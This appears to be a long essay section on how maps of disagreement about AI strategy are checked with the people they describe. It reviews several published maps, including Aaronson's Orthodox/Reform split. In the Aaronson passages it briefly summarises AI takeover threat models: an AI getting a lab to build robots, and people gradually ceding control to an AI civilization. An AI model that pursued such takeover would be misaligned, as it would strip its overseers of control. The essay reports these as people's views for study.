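Individual studies show that the results depend heavily on what participants receive. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, the researchers offered 31 participants transcripts of their group discussions to review. Seven reviewed them, and four of those gave minor feedback that didn't affect the analysis, such as clarifying words the transcriber couldn't make out. In *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, only two of 15 interviewees asked for a copy of their transcript.

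*Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, got much more from six participants by inviting them to work through the analysis with members of the research team. Together they used paper, posterboard and markers to lay out how the ideas were connected. The sessions confirmed some themes and led the researchers to revise concepts that didn't match participants' experience and to merge ideas that overlapped.

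A transcript contains a person's own words, so there is little to correct except transcription errors. Misunderstandings are more likely in the researcher's interpretation. If a mapmaker sends a member of the frontier camp only the quotation she plans to use, she is in effect asking him to check a transcript. She also needs to show him the entry she built from the quotation and any entries she says it conflicts with, and preferably discuss them with him.

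Showing people the findings creates other difficulties. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* warns reviewers not to treat member checking as a compulsory gold standard. Participants are often poorly placed to judge results that combine many anonymous interviews, and some ask to change what they originally said.

Participants may also forget what they said or change their minds. *Because my brain isn't as active as it should be* raises this concern because its interviewees had a progressive brain condition. The researchers presented their findings to two support groups for people with the same condition and their carers, rather than to the interviewees. The groups broadly agreed that the findings matched their experience. A mapmaker can likewise test a camp's entry by showing it to members whose essays she didn't use.

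### Why people don't reply, or agree too easily

The newspaper sources were asked why they hadn't complained, but in interview research the reasons given for silence are often the researchers' own guesses. For example, in a planned study of premature babies, *Exploring right ventricular function applicability in a prediction model*, the researchers will show parents their interview transcripts but not the analysis. They expect, plausibly, that many parents would be unreachable by the time the analysis was ready, that reading it would take time away from their families, and that it might bring back distressing memories.

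Polite agreement is harder to study, because it looks the same as sincere agreement. Porlezza and his colleagues cite a study by William Blankenburg which found that newspaper sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. The sources may have wanted to spare the reporters' feelings, but reporters may also describe people they know more accurately.

Someone who maps AI strategy may well know many of her reviewers. She could have a stranger send out the entries and collect the replies, or she could tell reviewers that she has put a deliberate error in one entry and ask them to find it. If a reviewer approves every entry, including one that reverses the camp's position, his approval means little. She should then tell all the reviewers which entry she altered, so that nobody keeps thinking she meant it.

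### When the text and the holder disagree

One of the San Jose articles quoted a physician as saying that babies should wear seat belts because a baby's head is "so much larger than the rest ..." that the baby can become a human missile. The physician objected that the head is larger only in proportion. The reporter replied that the statement came directly from his notes, and the physician conceded that he may have made the mistake himself.

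The physician rejected the article, though anyone who compared it with the notes would have approved it. Both were right, because the notes recorded what he said, but he was the better authority on what he meant.

A crux map mostly describes what people believe now, so if members of the halt camp reject an entry that faithfully summarizes their essays, the mapmaker should usually change it. But if the entry is about what the camp argued in 2023, the mapmaker should follow the essays, even if members now find that argument embarrassing. The map can include both the past and current views when the difference matters to the reader.

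Conversely, members of the frontier camp might accept "We would stop if our rivals did", although none of them has published anything like it. They may have always thought so without writing it down, or they may agree because it makes them look good. The mapmaker should say that the entry rests on replies to her questions, so that readers don't look for it in the essays.

The two checks also miss different things. Baethge and Jergas point out that none of the studies they reviewed looked for missing citations, because a reader who checks one sentence at a time sees only what the writer included. News sources, though, complained most about missing information. A map could pass a text check on every entry and still leave out the halt camp's main reason for wanting a halt, an omission that a member of the camp would probably notice.

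### Why these error rates don't apply to AI maps

We can't conclude that about half of all crux maps, or about a sixth of their entries, are wrong.

The percentage in dispute depends on whether the researcher counts stories or claims. Tillinghast's sources disputed something in nearly half the stories and alleged an average of 0.91 errors per story. If a typical story made twenty checkable claims, they would have disputed fewer than 5% of the claims. The choice of unit also matters for a map, because a map might have six entries or sixty, and an entry might contain one claim or five.

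Newspaper questionnaires also cover different errors, such as wrong ages and addresses, details that crux maps rarely include. They have no box for cases where the reporter states someone's belief correctly but wrongly presents it as the reason for their plan. News sources mostly answer for themselves, so the surveys can't measure how often writers attribute one person's view to a whole group. The medical studies compare one paper with another, while a single entry on a map may summarize dozens of essays by people who disagree.

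Reporters work to deadlines, while a mapmaker may have months, which might make her more accurate. But she has to describe people's beliefs, which are harder to get right than their job titles. This research doesn't show which difference matters more.

Even within medicine, the average doesn't predict particular cases well. Baethge and Jergas calculated a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which the result of a new study of the same kind would probably fall.

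## How published maps of AI disagreement were checked, and how often they err

Error rates for newspapers and medical papers don't carry over to crux maps, so the best evidence comes from the maps themselves. Several people have published maps meant to describe more than one position on AI, and their acknowledgments, disclosures and replies to readers show what checking they did. Most asked somebody for feedback, but none reports asking a sample of a camp's members whether they accept the map's description of their camp.

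### What draft readers overlooked

In August 2019, two researchers published a diagram of hypotheses that divide people who work on AI alignment. One box covers whether today's machine learning methods will scale up to human-level AI, and another covers whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly before then. Arrows show which hypotheses support or undermine one another, and which research approaches they favor. The researchers organized the diagram by hypothesis rather than by camp, so it doesn't show how many people hold each belief.

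Eight people gave feedback on drafts, including Eric Drexler, who is known for the idea that advanced AI might consist of many separate services instead of a single agent with its own goals. The diagram has a box for that idea, so his feedback comes close to a review by the idea's own author. But the makers didn't report what he asked them to change, or whether any reviewer accepted the description of their own view. They did warn that the diagram lacked the nuance to capture everyone's views.

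Readers found problems after publication. One asked why an arrow ran from AI systems that pursue goals to a scenario in which AI outcompetes people economically. One of the makers, replying some months after drawing the arrow, was no longer certain of the original reason because nobody had written it down in detail. The maker suggested a new reason, that systems competing with people are to some extent working against them and that having goals makes this worse. That may be right, but mapmakers can avoid having to guess at their own reasons by recording the reason and source for every entry.

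The same reader suggested pointing the arrow at a different box. The maker saw some connection there but thought it too weak to justify another line in a crowded picture. A missing arrow could therefore mean either that the makers saw no link or that they saw one and left it out, an ambiguity they could have resolved with a key.

Another reader noticed that the diagram left out beliefs about people, such as whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure. The maker agreed that this seemed to be a real crux. Someone who wants a halt because she expects companies to be careless could accept every box and arrow on the diagram without finding her own reason there. Asking her to approve each box would not have revealed this, so reviewers also need to be asked what is missing.

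Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. In 2021, a researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic published an overview of alignment research. It summarized a longer series that took about 70 hours of work, and more than 30 people gave feedback. The overview divided the field into five approaches, and within these it identified three accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe and three agendas for building safe AI. The author disclosed the new job and said the text was written before it.

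A reader asked whether any of those 30 people had disagreed with the categories. The author had received little feedback on them, because most reviewers had discussed the details of particular sections. The author expected people to find the categories "reasonable but controversial". So the categories, which determined who was grouped with whom, had received the least checking, even though this was probably the most widely reviewed map of its kind when it appeared, or at least the one with the most reported reviewers.

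The overview also covered only about half of the five accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe in a survey of AI researchers that the author pointed readers to. The researchers' opinions were often polarized, but on average they rated all five as equally plausible. Reviewers who correct the details of a section on one account may never ask why another account has no section. A mapmaker could ask them directly, "Would you divide the field this way, and which group would you put yourself in?"

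### Camps that nobody reports asking

The AI "tribes" in a guide for journalists are closer to what most people mean by camps. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, defines a tribe as people who see AI as more than a product or a job, share core beliefs about it, feel camaraderie, and have some common infrastructure such as events, funding or online forums. His tribes include:

- the AI safety community, which worries about catastrophe among other harms;
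- "Bluesky AI", a left-leaning coalition that grew out of research on bias and ethics and that he names after a social network;
- effective accelerationists, who want faster progress and little regulation;
- the Tech Right and the MAGA base, two groups that compete for influence over AI policy in Donald Trump's White House.

Justen discloses at the start that he works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This funder features prominently in his account of AI safety. Readers can use the disclosure to decide which passages to check first, but not to determine whether those passages are wrong. He is frank about the funder in places, reporting for example that its main donor was a major early investor in Anthropic.

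The guide describes the AI safety community in more detail than the others, including its history and its quarrels. Its description of Bluesky AI is much shorter, and Justen writes that this group tends to "despise AI products" even more than people who fear that AI will end the world. He coined the label and doesn't report checking the description with anyone it covers. Some of them may well recognize the hostility but reject the name, or say that the description fits Bluesky users but not the researchers whose work he cites. The uneven detail could reflect bias, but it could also reflect Justen's greater knowledge of the people he works among.

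Justen's entry on AI safety is detailed enough to show a split that a shorter entry would have missed. According to Justen, some in that community see Anthropic as a hypocrite that builds the technology it warns about, while others see it as a cautious company that may save the day. The second group argues that only a company at the frontier can do the alignment research needed on advanced systems, set standards that rivals feel pressure to adopt, and alert governments if something goes wrong. These groups are real counterparts of the invented halt and frontier camps, but Justen puts them in the same tribe. A map with a single column for "AI safety" would misdescribe one group or the other on whether careful companies should build advanced AI.

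Justen's definition of a tribe also leaves out some positions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a transformative but normal technology, like electricity. Justen describes their view but doesn't count it as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians on its behalf. That makes sense for journalists who want to know who has influence. But a crux map is meant to show which beliefs lead to which plans, and for that it doesn't matter whether the people who hold a belief are organized.

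One reader suggested that Justen also watch Catholic ethicists, citing the Vatican's guidelines on AI. This suggestion is about a camp missing from the guide, so it isn't evidence of whether the existing entries are right.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the American research organization RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) aim to channel polarized debates into work on concrete strategies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the human-level AI of the example map. They argue that people will realize the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI systems, and if a global security architecture keeps relations between rivals stable enough to make that possible. RAND's summary does not mention any check with people on the opposing sides.

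*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), a notice introducing a Chinese translation of the argument, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress in AI and another that views AI as an existential threat. This very short crux map defines the first camp by a plan and the second by a belief, so the two can overlap. Members of the invented frontier camp could fit both, since they build AI because they fear what someone less careful would build. They would have to choose between two descriptions that are both partly true of them.

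The notice also says that the translators followed the logic of the original but made editorial refinements. A member of either camp who objects to the wording would therefore first need to find out whether it came from RAND or the translators. Checking a map's entries in English does not verify their translations, so a mapmaker could ask a member who reads both languages to compare the versions.

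An earlier RAND project suggests another way to find cruxes. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing a national security crisis involving advanced AI. A mapmaker could run the same crisis twice, once with human-level AI expected in five years and once with it expected in thirty, and see whether participants' recommendations change. This would test a crux by what people choose, not only by what they predict they would choose. It would still be a game, though, and participants might recommend what they think an official would.

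### Maps drafted by language models

Language models have made maps very cheap to produce. They write all of the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, and its creator says a basic page costs about $3 to $6 and a better one $10 to $30. According to *About This Wiki*, the site should help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go, so a wrong entry could affect somebody's grant.

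The creator has the models write from something like the median view of longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future. Even if every entry reports the majority opinion correctly, the entries together may not describe any one person's views. Suppose a third of a group accepts beliefs A and B but rejects C, another third accepts A and C but rejects B, and the rest accept B and C but reject A. Two-thirds of the group accepts each belief, so a map of majority opinion would list all three, even though no member holds all three. Showing members one entry at a time would not reveal this problem, so a mapmaker should also ask some of them to read the whole column.

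An earlier copy of the wiki's index of disagreements, *Key Cruxes*, doesn't name anyone who holds a particular belief, so it can't attribute beliefs to the wrong people. It lists questions under headings such as accidents, misuse and solutions, including whether AI systems will seek power as a means to other goals and whether governance can keep pace with capabilities. Readers can't tell from the list who would answer yes, or what those people would do differently if they changed their minds. Another question, which links to a page on the wiki, is whether value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent, is a serious concern. According to the link's automatic description, that page contains only placeholders, so presumably no human editor had read the description.

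Longterm Wiki has a large checking system, but it uses software to compare the wiki's records with outside documents and doesn't involve the people who hold the views. The table's counts come from the wiki's *All Source Checks*, in a version whose displayed checks date from May 2026. The figure for other problems is the 1,363 records with issues minus the contradicted and outdated ones.

| Result of the check | Records | Share of all 10,239 |
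|---|---|---|
| Source confirms the record | 7,562 | 74% |
| Source contradicts the record | 141 | 1.4% |
| Source has newer information | 28 | 0.3% |
| Other problems, such as partial support | 1,194 | 12% |
| Software could not verify the record | 1,314 | 13% |

The site reports an accuracy rate of 98%, which is the number of confirmed records (7,562) divided by the total of confirmed, contradicted and outdated records (7,731). The rate falls to 85% if the denominator also includes records with other problems, and to 74% if records that the software couldn't verify are added too. All three figures are correct, but the 98% leaves out every record that a source supports only in part. Those records are often the interesting ones on a crux map. For example, an essay that calls a treaty unlikely partly supports an entry that says governments "cannot" agree to one.

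Most of the records on display also differ from the entries in a crux map. They give a charity's revenue, a founder's year of birth or the city where an organization is headquartered. The wiki also stores experts' positions on cruxes, and an automated pipeline grades the quality of its pages. A high score for revenue figures is little evidence that the experts' positions are recorded correctly.

The *New York Times* published an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as a quotation from him, because the tool had presented it as one. The editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), says that the reporter should have checked, and that Poilievre had not called politicians who changed allegiance "turncoats" in the speech that the corrected article quotes. Poilievre might agree with the summary's substance, and so could endorse a sentence he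 never said. A mapmaker therefore needs to check a model's quotations against the original text even when someone who holds the view approves the entry.

An analysis of AI debates on Twitter, now X, carries the same danger. It gives each camp a motto in quotation marks but names no speaker, so a hurried reader could take the motto for something a member wrote. Its makers used language models for much of the work. They started with about 50 hand-picked accounts, followed the links from these to others, and had a model score how much each account's owner posted about AI. They then collected about 400,000 posts from roughly 740 accounts. A model summarized each person's views, and grouping the summaries produced five camps, among them "High P(doom)ers", whose members think AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe.

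The makers left out organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which reduced the most famous people's influence on the result. The starting list still affected who was included, since a person followed by nobody near that list would be hard to find. The makers don't report asking any of the 740 whether they accept the motto or belong in the group, though they could easily have messaged them.

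In a second part of the analysis, GPT-5 extracted claims from 10,000 posts on Bluesky, which stood in for the political left, and 10,000 on Truth Social, which stood in for the right. The model listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, citing posts as evidence. The researchers found that a cited post sometimes meant the opposite of what the model had inferred, because its writer was joking or being sarcastic, but they don't say how often this happened. Sarcastic posts are especially bad evidence of what a camp believes, since the writer may be stating the opposing camp's belief to mock it.

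The makers also wrote that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, against 15% on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that their chart seemed to show that 64% of the Bluesky claims were only somewhat negative and 15% were very negative. One of the makers agreed that this was worth pointing out and called the work exploratory, but remained much more confident that positive posts were scarce on Bluesky. The reader caught the overstatement by comparing the sentence with the chart above it, without consulting either side.

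The most extensive corrections followed a 2026 map of open problems in alignment, which one researcher built with help from language models. The map has a row for each research agenda and a column for each problem. The researcher also had a model write formal proofs about some of the problems, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. One proof showed that debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right, can certify a false claim if the judge makes a mistake.

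A reader objected that the result about a correct judge wasn't a crux for anything. The researcher conceded that it restated the rules of the simplified game and was "not an alignment crux". The proof was still valid, but while a computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, it can't confirm that anyone's plan depends on that conclusion.

When asked about the map's summary of the evidence for his project, one developer called it very cursory and added that the evidence had grown since the evaluation. His review, which came after publication, showed that the entry was both incomplete and outdated. By late August, readers' comments had led the researcher to revise the table, the evidence behind it and a diagram of how the problems depend on each other. The researcher also dropped an earlier claim that one proposal offered a separate route around several of the problems.

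In the original table, the row for the researcher's own work had entries in nearly every column, while other rows had many gaps. The researcher said this was because they knew that work best. An empty cell might mean that nobody was working on a problem, or that the researcher hadn't recognized the work of people who were.

### The maps and their checks

| Map | Maker | Whom or what it describes | Reported check | Corrections or complaints |
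|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 diagram of alignment hypotheses | Two researchers | Hypotheses and the approaches they favor | Eight people gave feedback on drafts | Makers agreed that a crux was missing and couldn't be sure why they had drawn one arrow |
| 2021 overview of alignment | A researcher new to Anthropic | Researchers' approaches and motives | More than 30 people gave feedback, but little of it on the categories | A reader's question revealed the gap in the checking |
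| Guide to AI tribes | Justen, whose employer receives money from Coefficient Giving | Political and intellectual groups | None | A reader proposed another group |
| RAND paper on AGI strategy | Predd and colleagues | Polarized debates over AGI | None in RAND's summary | None known |
| Longterm Wiki | Language models under one person's direction | Roughly the median longtermist view, and experts' positions | Software compared records with documents | Software marked 141 records as contradicted |
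| Analysis of online AI debates | Two people using language models | Five groups on Twitter, and users of Bluesky and Truth Social | None with the people described | A reader noticed that text and chart disagreed |
| 2026 map of open problems | One researcher using language models | Research agendas | Public request for corrections | Researcher revised the table and dropped a claim |

The table doesn't show which maps are most accurate. The makers who report the most complaints also invited detailed comments from specialists, and a map with an empty last column may have had less attentive readers. The table does show that a word like "feedback" is a vague description of how a map was checked, since feedback can come from someone who holds the view described, a friend or a piece of software, and each will catch different errors.

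### Language models in place of holders

The person who grouped the Twitter accounts also built a chatbot to speak for the "High P(doom)ers". He imagined five such "digital twins", one per camp, commenting on new papers. A mapmaker could also ask the twins to judge the entries on her map. This would save weeks of recruiting, but there are several reasons to distrust the twins' answers.

Twins may agree with a map because both were made from the same material. If a model summarizes a camp's posts, writes the map's entry from that summary, and then uses the same summary to answer for the camp, its approval shows only that the model is consistent. If it took a sarcastic post seriously when writing the summary, it would probably accept the resulting entry.

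Models may also give a camp's members one opinion where they have several. Suppose 70% of the halt camp accepts an entry. Of twenty members chosen at random, about fourteen will accept it. But if a mapmaker asks a model twenty times to answer as a typical member, and the model gives the most likely answer each time, it will accept the entry all twenty times. She would report 100% endorsement and miss the minority's objections. Telling the model to vary its answers would produce some rejections, but she would have no reason to think that the number was right or that the reasons given were the minority's real ones.

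A model might also caricature a camp. If it was trained on far more text by the halt camp's most prominent author than by anyone else, it might portray the "typical member" as insisting that nobody will ever solve alignment. The experiments with *Question Time* and the party statements suggest that neither human judges nor another model would reliably catch this. Those experiments used older models on other subjects, so they are a reason to test a newer model rather than dismiss it.

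None of the mapmakers in the table reports comparing a model's verdicts with those of the people it was supposed to represent.

A model that fails as a substitute for a camp's members might still be useful as a filter. Suppose 10% of a map's entries are wrong, and a model accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 entries, it will accept 855 right ones and 70 wrong ones, so 7.6% of the accepted entries will be wrong, only slightly less than the original 10%. But it will reject 45 right entries and 30 wrong ones, so 40% of the rejected entries will be wrong. The mapmaker could take the rejected entries to real members first. She would still need to have some of the accepted ones checked, because they include 70 of the 100 errors.

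Asking the same model more times doesn't help much, because its systematic errors appear in all its answers. Using models from several companies might give more varied answers, though the models were probably trained on many of the same websites.

### How often maps misstate a camp

Nobody appears to have audited a representative sample of crux maps, so how often they misstate a camp's views is unknown. An audit would have to choose maps without regard to their reputation, ask people who hold each view about the entries describing it, and compare the results with how often those people accept each other's statements of the view. The wiki's 10,239 checks are by far the largest set of results for any of these maps, but they cover a single site and mostly compare factual records with documents.

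Public complaints can't replace an audit. Turning a count of complaints into an error rate requires knowing how many entries knowledgeable holders of the views had read, and how many errors they had noticed but not mentioned. Both numbers are missing for every map in the table. The newspaper surveys show that the second could be large, since sources told the newspaper about only around one in ten of the stories in which they found factual errors.

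Complaints also differ in kind. The reader who questioned an arrow on the 2019 diagram may have found an error or misunderstood the arrow. The reader who proposed adding Catholic ethicists didn't claim that an existing entry was false. Adding these complaints together would give a total with no clear meaning, and comparing totals between maps would be worse, because the totals also depend on how closely people read each map. One person noticed missing arrows on the 2019 diagram after starting to rebuild it in other software. Few readers look at a map that closely, and a map will seem less accurate if one of them happens to examine it.

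Even a proper audit could yield very different headlines depending on the unit. Suppose a map has 12 entries, each of which is right with probability 0.9, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 12 are right is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

so about 72% of such maps contain at least one misstatement. "One entry in ten is wrong" and "nearly three-quarters of maps are wrong" would describe the same maps. The average map would contain 1.2 misstatements. About 28% of maps would have none, 38% would have one, 23% would have two, and 11% would have three or more.

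The table gives the share of maps with at least one misstatement for other lengths and levels of accuracy, again assuming independent errors.

| Chance that each entry is right | 6 entries | 12 entries | 60 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 74% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 47% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 46% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 11% | 45% |

If one wrong entry makes a map flawed, a mapmaker who gets 99% of entries right will produce a flawed map almost half the time when her maps have 60 entries. Someone who gets only 90% right will do about as well with 6 entries. Counting flawed maps therefore penalizes long ones, and a mapmaker could improve her record by leaving out whatever is hard to describe. If wrong entries are counted instead, she could lower her error rate by splitting one easy claim into three.

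The errors are unlikely to be independent, because some mapmakers are more careful than others and one misunderstanding can cause errors in several entries. Suppose half of all 12-entry maps come from careful people who get each entry right with probability 0.98, and half from careless people who do so with probability 0.82. The average is still 0.9, but about 56% of all maps would contain a misstatement, including 22% of the careful ones and 91% of the careless ones. If one mapmaker in ten got every entry wrong and the rest made no errors, the share would be only 10%, and if the errors were spread so that every map had at least one, it would be 100%. Knowing that a tenth of entries are wrong therefore tells us very little about how many maps contain an error.

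Clustering also affects how large an audit would need to be. If 10% of entries are wrong and an auditor checks 200 independent entries, her estimate will usually fall within about 4 percentage points of the truth. But suppose she takes 12 entries from each of about 17 maps. Entries from the same map tend to be right or wrong together, which multiplies the variance of her estimate by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

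where *m* is the number of entries she takes from each map and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two entries on the same map. With ρ = 0.1, the variance is 2.1 times as large, and the margin grows to about 6 points. She could then report only that somewhere between 4% and 16% of entries are wrong.

If 100 suitable maps exist, she would do better to take two entries from each, which would bring the margin back to a little over 4 points. Either way, with twenty judges per entry, she would need 4,000 verdicts from people who hold the views described, and more for the baseline statements by real members. There are few specialists in AI strategy, so many would have to judge dozens of entries each.

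## Maps of AI disagreement drawn from inside one camp

Some people who map AI strategy disagreements openly belong to one of the camps they describe. They know their own side's reasons firsthand, but may know the other side's mostly from arguing with it. Members of the other camp have replied in detail to several of these maps. Their objections can also be wrong, so it helps to check both the map's description and the objection against what the camp has written.

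### Orthodox and Reform

In *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI, divided people who worry about AI into two branches, Orthodox and Reform, named after branches of Judaism. He identified the Orthodox branch with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and put himself in the Reform branch. His list of eight differences contrasts what the Orthodox believe with what "we" believe.

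Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress and defended the Orthodox side, replied to all eight entries. He thought the first four were lopsided but basically right, and the last four were unfair.

| Aaronson's entry on the Orthodox | Kokotajlo's correction | Misstatement, if he is right |
|---|---|---|
| They worry most that an AI could go from seeming harmless to plotting to kill everyone within hours or days | Even Yudkowsky has often suggested longer periods, such as six months | Belief |
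| They talk a lot about a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI, whereas Reform worries more that the act would cause a disaster | They worry about that too, but think someone will build a misaligned AI if nobody acts | Role as a crux |
| They want to repudiate the norms of mainstream science as too slow | They would love mainstream scientists to join them, but doubt that science will change fast enough | Belief |
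| They think pure intelligence would let an AI seize whatever physical resources it needs | They know it would need power and ways to act in the world, but expect a smart AI to get these fairly easily | Strength |

Aaronson replied that these corrections were "quibbles" that left the basic disagreement intact. That is fair for some of them but not for all.

The objection about speed is weaker than it looks. Aaronson remembered Yudkowsky talking about hours or days and asked whether anyone could find a link. Yudkowsky had written in an early essay that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", so Aaronson left out the weeks but didn't invent the view. His entry could still misdescribe the camp in 2022, because Kokotajlo himself had been predicting a few months to a few years, though he had recently moved toward faster estimates. The entry should have said whose view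 it described and when that person expressed it.

The correction about pivotal acts matters because someone who relied on Aaronson's entry would warn the Orthodox that such an act might backfire, which they already believe. Aaronson said he was glad to learn this and suggested a different crux. He thinks people know too little about what a useful pivotal act would involve for the concept to help.

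Aaronson had a basis for his entry on the power of intelligence. He said he had spent 15 years reading comments in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI emailing instructions to a laboratory, which unwittingly makes the tiny robots the AI needs to take over the world. But Vanessa Kosoy, another critic of the map, considered it fairly minor whether an AI could take over from almost nothing. She expects that if AI improves slowly, people will gradually let it run everything because it is better and cheaper, and will end up facing an AI civilization that controls the machinery they need to survive. She would still fear extinction if Aaronson were right about the limits of intelligence, so for her the entry presents a belief as a crux when it isn't one. Kokotajlo thought the crux might be how hard it would be for an AI to find human allies.

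Kosoy also objected to an entry Kokotajlo had accepted, which says the Orthodox have limited interest in safety research on existing systems. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised some of this research and that MIRI had its own project on language models. Her objection mostly fails, because Aaronson had written "limited" and these examples would only refute a claim that the camp had no interest.

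One accepted entry hid a large disagreement about timing. Aaronson wrote that Reform expects people to use AI to threaten humanity's survival "much earlier" than an AI could do so by itself. Kokotajlo accepted the description of his own side's view but guessed that the gap would be about a year, with about a 5% chance that people would destroy the world in that year. Aaronson guessed that the gap would be decades. Including both estimates of the gap would have made the map far more informative than "much earlier" did.

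Aaronson also overstated a belief on his own side. He wrote that Reform sees winning public support as "something close to a deontological imperative", or a duty that doesn't depend on the consequences. Kokotajlo asked whether he would stick to it even if that would probably doom the world. Aaronson replied that people should act without public support if that were the only way to save the world, though he doubted that anyone could ever be sure enough that it was. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* thought most people in AI safety were wary of public outreach. If so, many of the researchers Aaronson counted as Reform may not have shared his view.

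### Readers who fit neither branch

One reader of Aaronson's list agreed with six of the statements on one side and two on the other. Another sided with Reform on five, with the Orthodox on two, and with neither on the last. Each reader's mixed score is very weak evidence that the two branches don't exist.

Suppose that the eight questions have nothing to do with each other, and a reader picks a side on each as if by tossing a coin. The chance of a six-to-two split in either direction is

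2 × C(8, 6) / 2^8 = 56/256 ≈ 22%

Now suppose instead that the branches are real, and that members choose their own branch's statement 80% of the time. The chance of choosing it exactly six times is

C(8, 6) × 0.8^6 × 0.2^2 ≈ 29%

A reader who agrees with one side on six questions and the other on two is about as likely whether the branches are real or the answers are coin tosses. A group of readers would be more informative. If the answers were coin tosses, only about 7% of readers, or one or two in twenty, would agree with one side on at least seven of the eight questions, compared with about 50%, or ten in twenty, if the branches were real.

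The reader with the six-to-two split later accepted that opinions probably do cluster, sometimes for good reasons. For instance, people who expect human-level AI to come from larger versions of current systems have more reason to study those systems. The reader mainly worried that people would drift toward whichever of the two labels was closer and stop exploring other positions. In *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, another commenter complained that the religious labels reinforce the idea that AI safety is a religion and split the field into ideological groups. Both complaints are about what the labels might do to the field, so they could be justified even if every entry were accurate, and a mapmaker could answer them by choosing plainer names.

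A third commenter in that discussion summarized Aaronson's view as being that AI will eventually become aligned, and objected that he had no evidence for it. Aaronson's post makes no such claim. In the comments under it, he put the chance of human extinction in the next century at one in six or more, and said that AI would more likely than not have played a role.

Six months later, in slides also called *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), Aaronson gave his own branch a different place on the map. He set it beside "AI ethics", whose adherents worry about dystopia, and "AI alignment", whose adherents worry about an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing a pointless goal. He advised people to start wherever they could make progress, whatever their worry. People in either camp could accept this, so Reform now looked more like a way of choosing research projects than a set of beliefs.

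### One factor to explain everyone

The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, tried to explain the disagreement with a single factor. His best guess was that some people "other" AI systems more than he does, meaning that they see them as a rival group. Hanson sees AI systems as humanity's descendants, who may differ from their ancestors as every generation does.

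One reader thought Hanson's description captured the whole disagreement, but others said it misdescribed them. One argued that people who worry about AI expect it to have no values at all rather than foreign ones. If automated factories kept building self-driving cars after everyone had died, this reader said, there would be nobody to call a descendant. Another denied believing, as Hanson had claimed the worried side does, that all members of each group share some essence. This reader had nearly the opposite concern, that possible AI systems vary far more than people do and that most of the goals they might have would be terrible for us. Yudkowsky had made this argument in essays from 2008, so the objection matches the camp's own texts.

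Hanson's factor combines a belief, that AI systems are all alike, with an explanation, that people fear AI because they treat it as an outsider. Camp members have less authority over the explanation than over the belief. One reader accused Hanson of psychologizing legitimate concerns, which fairly describes what he did but doesn't show that he was wrong.

Some of the replies suggest that he had found a crux, at least for a few people. One reader said that he would welcome being replaced by AI systems if he could be sure that they would be conscious. Another took the opposite view, writing that it would be as grave a failure for everyone's descendants to copy their minds into computers and then kill themselves as for them all to become paperclips. This reader would object to replacement even by copies of human minds. A mapmaker could ask people on the worried side, "Suppose you knew that the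 AI systems would be conscious and would care about some of what you care about. Would you still try to stop them from replacing us?"

Hanson also cited a forecasting exercise on four risks, in which long discussion narrowed the gap between subject experts and skilled forecasters on every risk except AI. A reader offered a simpler explanation than othering: nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change all have a history or a body of science that can force people to agree, and AI has much less of either. Both explanations fit the result, so the exercise doesn't favor Hanson's.

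### Ethics against Alignment

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Another group of researchers complained that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and away from harms that AI companies were already causing. The exchange strengthened a popular map that divides the debate into "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps.

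Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, set out to correct this map. They call the stereotyped camps Ethics and Alignment. According to the stereotype, Ethics cares mainly about harms such as bias and the mistreatment of workers, regards these problems as social, and dismisses recent excitement about AI as hype. Alignment cares mainly about extinction, regards the problem as technical, and thinks the excitement is justified. They object that real people's views overlap across the camps, that people disagree with others in their supposed camp, and that they often hold positions neither stereotype covers. In the terms used for the example map, the error they identify is mainly a misstatement about holders.

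Bristow and colleagues nonetheless keep more of the binary than their title implies. They suggest that the two camps disagree partly because they differ on how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment thinks people will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can control, while Ethics thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also keep the stereotypes' claim that Ethics has more faith in developers' ability to prevent harm. They don't report asking a sample of either group about any of this.

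The objection is right that a researcher's work on biased hiring software doesn't show that she thinks extinction is impossible. But people do disagree about whether AI could escape control, even if some of them also worry about bias, and the map can still show that disagreement. Whether the disagreement is a crux depends on which conclusion is at issue. The paper reports that both groups support many of the same policies, so someone who changed her mind about uncontrollable AI might fear different things but still want the same laws.

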